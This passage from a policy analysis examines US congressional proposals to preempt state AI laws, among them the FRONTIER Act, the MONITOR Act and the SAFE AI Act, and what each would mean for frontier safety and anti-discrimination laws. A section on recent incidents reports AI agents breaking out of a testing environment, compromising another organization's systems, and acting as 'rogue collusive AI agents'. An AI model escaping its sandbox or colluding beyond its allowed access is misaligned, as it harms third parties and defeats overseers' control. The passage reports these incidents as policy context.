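Civil rights groups had a different complaint. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quotes Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights calling it "unacceptable" to leave civil rights behind. The sponsors can point out that their draft preserves state civil rights laws and rules on the use of AI, but it would create no federal protection against biased AI decisions, so people in states without such rules would gain none. The uncertainty about laws like Colorado's also gives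 these groups reason not to rely on the sponsors' assurances.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed an open letter against any preemption of state AI laws. Labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Trahan presented the draft as a bill that "protects workers". It would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and to estimate its share of the job losses, but it would not give workers a right to keep their jobs.

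Some industry groups were also opposed, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Obernolte and Trahan stressed that they had published a draft to collect comments, and argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined them, defended the clause as setting a national standard for building models while still letting states protect children.

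The draft would give little relief from state law to the businesses that complained most about Colorado's AI law. McGuireWoods advises that the frontier requirements won't apply to most companies that only use AI. The logistics company in the earlier example would still need its bias audit in New York City and, from January 2027, have to notify applicants in Denver.

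## Whether frontier safety laws could be spared in a narrower deal

Congress could end the dispute over state AI laws by overriding algorithmic discrimination laws and leaving the frontier safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, alone, or by replacing those two with federal rules and leaving discrimination laws alone. It could also set minimum federal standards for frontier safety and override neither kind of law. Congress had enacted none of these options by early December 2026, but several bills and drafts since July had come close to one of them.

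| Deal | Who gains | Who loses | Closest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override discrimination laws, spare frontier safety laws | Employers, lenders, landlords and their software vendors | Applicants, borrowers and tenants | Part of the White House framework of March 2026 |
| Replace frontier safety laws with federal rules, spare discrimination laws | Large developers, and the public if the federal rules are strict and enforced | States that want to go further | FRONTIER Act as introduced in July |
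| Set a federal floor, spare both | States, safety groups and civil rights groups | Developers, who would answer to federal and state regulators | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act draft |

### Overriding only discrimination laws

Congress could easily write a narrower deal by taking the White House framework, deleting its ban on state rules about AI development, and keeping its ban on undue burdens on the use of AI. Businesses could then challenge New York City's bias audits and Colorado's notices to applicants, but the statute would give no one grounds to challenge safety framework requirements.

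The best argument for a deal that spares frontier safety laws is that removing them would leave a bigger legal gap than removing algorithmic discrimination laws. An employer that no longer had to audit its hiring tool would still be barred from discriminating, because ordinary civil rights law covers decisions made with software. But without SB 53, no older law would make an AI laboratory explain how it keeps a model from helping with a biological weapon. The deal would also relieve thousands of businesses of paperwork, while keeping requirements for about a dozen companies that can easily afford to comply.

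The civil rights objection is that a right is of little use to people who can't tell when it has been violated. In the earlier hiring example, 100 of the 400 women passed, and 160 would have passed at the men's rate, but no rejected woman could work that out from her own rejection. She could see the gap in a published audit and learn from a notice that software was involved. Without them, she might have to sue first and hope to find the evidence later. She could also expect less help from the federal government, since the FTC gave up disparate-impact claims in August.

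She could also ask why she should give up bias audits to protect frontier safety laws. A supporter of the deal could answer that a catastrophe would also kill the job applicants whom the audits protect. That is a good reason to keep SB 53, but not a reason to drop bias audits. The two kinds of law don't need the same regulators or burden the same companies, and they are connected only because the deal needs votes to pass.

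Few powerful groups would push for a deal that spared frontier safety laws. The US Chamber of Commerce would get much of what it wants, but the large AI developers and their investors, who have the most money in the campaign, would get almost nothing. Colorado has already weakened its algorithmic discrimination law. The White House would have to accept frontier safety laws in California and New York after calling a similar bill in Utah unfixable. No known bill since July takes this form.

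### The case for one federal rule and the case for the states

Frontier risk is a better subject for national law than most. A company can release the same model in every state on the same day, and a cyberattack or an epidemic would not stay in the developer's home state. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and weapons experts needed to judge some of these dangers. In an announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, argued for "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" instead of a fifty-state patchwork. Obernolte and Trahan make the same demand in the title of *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

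States can reply that Congress may not pass a law even when a problem is national. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, compared the delay with Congress's failure to regulate social media. He was arguing for a federal law, but the delay he criticized is also a reason a state legislature might not want to wait for one.

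The states have also done much of the drafting for a federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's computing threshold and defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures. CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus, in state bills and elsewhere, on publishing safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is implementing SB 53, argues that the state's choices will matter for AI governance nationally and abroad. If California finds some of the required reports useless, Congress can learn from that before copying the requirement.

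The risk is national, which is a strong argument for a federal law but a weaker one for removing state laws, because removal is justified only if those laws also burden developers. The burden is currently small, since a developer can write one framework that satisfies both California's and New York's laws. It would grow if several states required separate audits or approvals, and Illinois has already added an audit requirement.

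### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is the clearest example of a deal that would preempt state frontier safety laws but spare algorithmic discrimination laws.

The bill sorts companies by what they spend on AI as well as by revenue, both measured over the previous 36 months:

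- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report with each new model.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows it.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a federally licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

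The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to stop developing, releasing or internally using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

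These powers are the best argument for the deal. California's attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but cannot stop a dangerous model. If the federal government used the powers in the bill, trading SB 53 for them would probably make the public safer.

The bill also has supporters outside Congress. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favors a competitive market of independent verifiers, said the bill shows Congress "can move fast and still get this right", according to Capitol Releases. The Alliance for a Better Future called it one of the strongest efforts yet at a federal framework.

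### Which state laws the July bill would override

Section 9 prevents states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how a developer manages that risk, or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in a summary that the clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

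The word "new" makes the text less clear than the summary. It might mean duties beyond those in the federal act, which would preempt SB 53's framework requirement. It might also mean duties that a state creates after Congress acts, so SB 53 would survive but California could not add to it. The text bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which fits the first reading better, as does the summary. But courts start with the text, and California would have a credible argument that SB 53's duties are not new because they predate the federal act.

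The July bill threatens discrimination laws much less than the June draft, the Great American AI Act, did. The June draft's broader preemption clause put the developer duties in Colorado's replacement law at risk, but the July bill reaches only rules about catastrophic risk. Colorado could still require a vendor to document its training data for employers, and California could keep AB 2013, its law on training-data summaries. Section 9 also expressly lets states regulate how businesses use AI, including through civil rights law.

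That last protection applies only if the state doesn't impose duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing a model. This condition is better read as limiting only the exception, though a vendor might cite it against Colorado. A law that the main clause doesn't override doesn't need an exception, and Colorado's documents on hiring tools have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Read literally, the bill would override mild state frontier laws but leave some room for harsh ones. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they are not developer disclosures, audits or incident reports. A state might also be able to pass a much stricter law, such as one requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, which was part of California's vetoed SB 1047. Section 9 bars states from requiring certification or approval before release, but a shutdown requirement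 isn't obviously in any of the three areas. A developer would argue that such a requirement obstructs the federal scheme.

### What could go wrong with that trade

The best objection is that states would certainly lose their powers but would receive federal protection only if federal officials were willing to provide it. The June draft suspended state laws for three years, whereas Section 9 has no expiry date, so a state would need a new act of Congress to get its powers back even if the Commerce Department never used its own.

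The federal duties would also start late. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, but nothing in section 9 delays the preemption. If the president signed such a bill on February 1, 2027, California would lose its framework requirement that day, assuming a court applied the clause to existing laws. The federal requirement might not bind developers until February 1, 2028.

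Some companies covered by SB 53 would be exempt under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a company with $800 million in yearly revenue trains a frontier model after spending $900 million on AI in three years. SB 53 treats it as a large developer that must publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require neither a framework nor an audit because the company has spent less than $1 billion, and California could no longer require either. The federal test does cover some companies that California's doesn't, such as a laboratory that has spent $2 billion and has only $100 million in revenue.

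The problem could grow because the Commerce Department can raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build a dangerous model with less computing power and money. States could not fill the gap with their own disclosure rules, because section 9 covers all AI developers, not just those big enough to have federal duties.

State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, which partly addresses these worries. But a federal lawsuit over violations of the duties involving licensed evaluators would put a state's case over the same violations on hold. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore stall the state's case by filing a suit and pursuing it slowly. The bill would also bar state-law claims against licensed evaluators over a catastrophe, leaving only a federal claim for willful misconduct that caused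 death or serious injury.

As introduced, the bill would have states rely on a federal office that doesn't exist yet. A state could accept the exchange if Congress fixed the timing and let the state regain its powers if the office failed to act.

### A federal floor

Targeted News Service reports that Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, also in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

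All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues find the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

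| Bill or draft | State frontier safety laws | State discrimination laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | Would override duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Spares them |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft, September | Would override state AI laws, exact scope unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's bill, October | Would override some state laws, wording to change | Unclear |
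| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Spares stronger laws, according to Hashim and colleagues | No known clause against them |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Spares stronger laws, according to Hashim and colleagues | No known clause against them |
| MONITOR Act, December | Spares stronger laws, according to Hashim and colleagues | No known clause against them |

The argument for a federal floor is that it would add protections without taking any away. The federal minimum wage works this way, and states can set higher ones. With a floor, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would also still apply during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures start. If a later administration stopped enforcing the federal rules, states could keep enforcing their own.

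Developers can fairly object that federal approval might take months of work on each model and still leave them subject to a different decision in California or New York. Trump's complaint about needing approval from 50 states was wrong about existing laws, but under a federal floor a state could create its own approval system. Many developers would have little reason to support such a bill, and it may not pass without their support.

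Sparing "stronger" state laws makes sense when a state and Congress regulate the same thing. For example, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stronger than a 15-day one. But a bias audit is neither stronger nor weaker than a rule on biological weapons, so a careful drafter would say that the bill leaves unrelated state laws alone. A bill limited to frontier models shouldn't displace a hiring law anyway, but saying so explicitly would spare states a lawsuit.

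A federal law that didn't mention preemption would be riskier for frontier laws, because a court can infer preemption even when Congress hasn't written it into the statute. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a drug's label did not prevent an injured patient from suing under state law. A developer with federal approval for a model might still argue that California was second-guessing a federal safety decision. An express clause preserving state law would make that argument much harder.

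### The September Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

The Senate talks could lead Congress to regulate frontier AI and override state laws on both frontier safety and algorithmic discrimination, a worse result for the states than any of the three deals. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, is negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

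The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text by mid-September. If it overrides only state rules on catastrophic risk, it resembles the July FRONTIER Act. If it overrides every state AI law, Congress would be giving up bias protections, among other state laws, to get federal frontier rules, and people turned down by a hiring tool would get nothing in return. Klobuchar has publicly insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models, but that condition concerns frontier safety and would not protect bias audits.

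Civil rights groups have reason to worry about being left out. IAPP wrote of the June draft that discrimination by AI had become "anathema" to Republicans in this Congress, although a bipartisan report had discussed it in the previous Congress, when Obernolte co-chaired the House task force on AI. Omitting the subject helps a frontier bill win Republican votes, and does no harm as long as the preemption clause omits it too. The July bill threatens fewer state laws than the June draft, which partly meets the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' complaint about that draft, but it still adds no federal protection against biased decisions.

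Anthropic's bill, which Politico published on October 16, is a version of the trade with weaker federal rules. It would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to a company spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). But The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a license and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court.

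In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. He cited criticism from Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic conceded that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

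That wording matters because Anthropic's June policy framework had asked for narrow preemption that left consumer protection to the states. A narrow clause could still be a bad deal if the accompanying federal rules are weak. The backlash suggests that safety groups will judge such a bill by the federal duties it imposes as well as by how many state laws it displaces.

### What has moved the bargaining

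Security incidents have made it harder to override frontier laws without offering anything in return. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the administration's statements and actions after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Axios reports that Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity days before the House draft came out in June. The order can't replace SB 53, since a later president could revoke it, but it makes it awkward for the White House to argue that frontier safety needs no rules.

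The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents affected Congress more directly. In August, George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill to monitor AI systems that do AI research. The announcement from Whitesides's office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, cites a system that broke out of its testing environment and compromised another organization's systems. In September, Schiff wrote about researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

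Republicans with power over any deal have also become more open to safety rules. Cruz, a leading supporter of the 2025 moratorium, is now discussing rules on biological and nuclear risks. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By December, the force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the 31st.

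These changes give developers more reason to want a statute that settles both federal and state requirements, because they already face federal demands without having won any relief from state law. Democrats may feel less need to give up state powers in exchange for federal oversight if the administration is introducing some of it anyway. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach.

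None of the incidents involved biased hiring or lending, and they have not made Republicans more supportive of algorithmic discrimination laws. Those laws may still be less likely to be preempted now, because Congress has turned to a subject that the main House bill can address without affecting them.

### The votes each deal needs

An ordinary bill needs a House majority, in practice 60 Senate votes, and the president's signature. Republicans held 53 Senate seats going into the midterms, so even if united they needed seven Democrats. Democrats won in November and will have more influence from January, but they will also be short of 60 Senate seats, and Trump can veto what they pass.

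A bill that overrode only discrimination laws would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. It seems unlikely that seven would vote against civil rights protections just to keep state safety laws that already exist. Republicans could try budget reconciliation again, but the 2025 moratorium failed when they tried to pass it that way.

A trade like the July FRONTIER Act has the most plausible path, since that bill began with sponsors from both parties. It would still have to win over Democrats who think the federal rules are too weak and Republicans who think they are too strict. Tech Policy Press reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had led the earlier bipartisan task force with Obernolte. ArcaMax quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure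 AI, who objected that states had already done more for child safety and consumers than the June draft would, by a wide margin. The July bill's narrower clause leaves those state laws in place, which addresses much of his objection.

A federal floor should attract most Democrats, but it would also need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Maloy of Utah is so far the only Republican backing the SAFE AI Act. It is unclear whether Obernolte, who introduced the July FRONTIER Act, supports the revised version, which drops the preemption clause. Trump might accept federal approval of models, but he would abandon the central demand of his December order if he signed a bill that leaves SB 53 in force.

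When the two parties have negotiated, they have been more likely to trade away frontier safety laws than to spare them. The June House draft and the July bill would override these laws, and the September Senate draft probably would too. Few Republicans are known to support the proposals that would spare them, and Democrats may be asking for more than they expect to get.

Before the election, Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would force through a bill of their choosing in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress meets. They thought the Thune and Klobuchar bill was still a long way from a deal. H.R. 9925 expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with more Democrats and less reason to accept its July wording.
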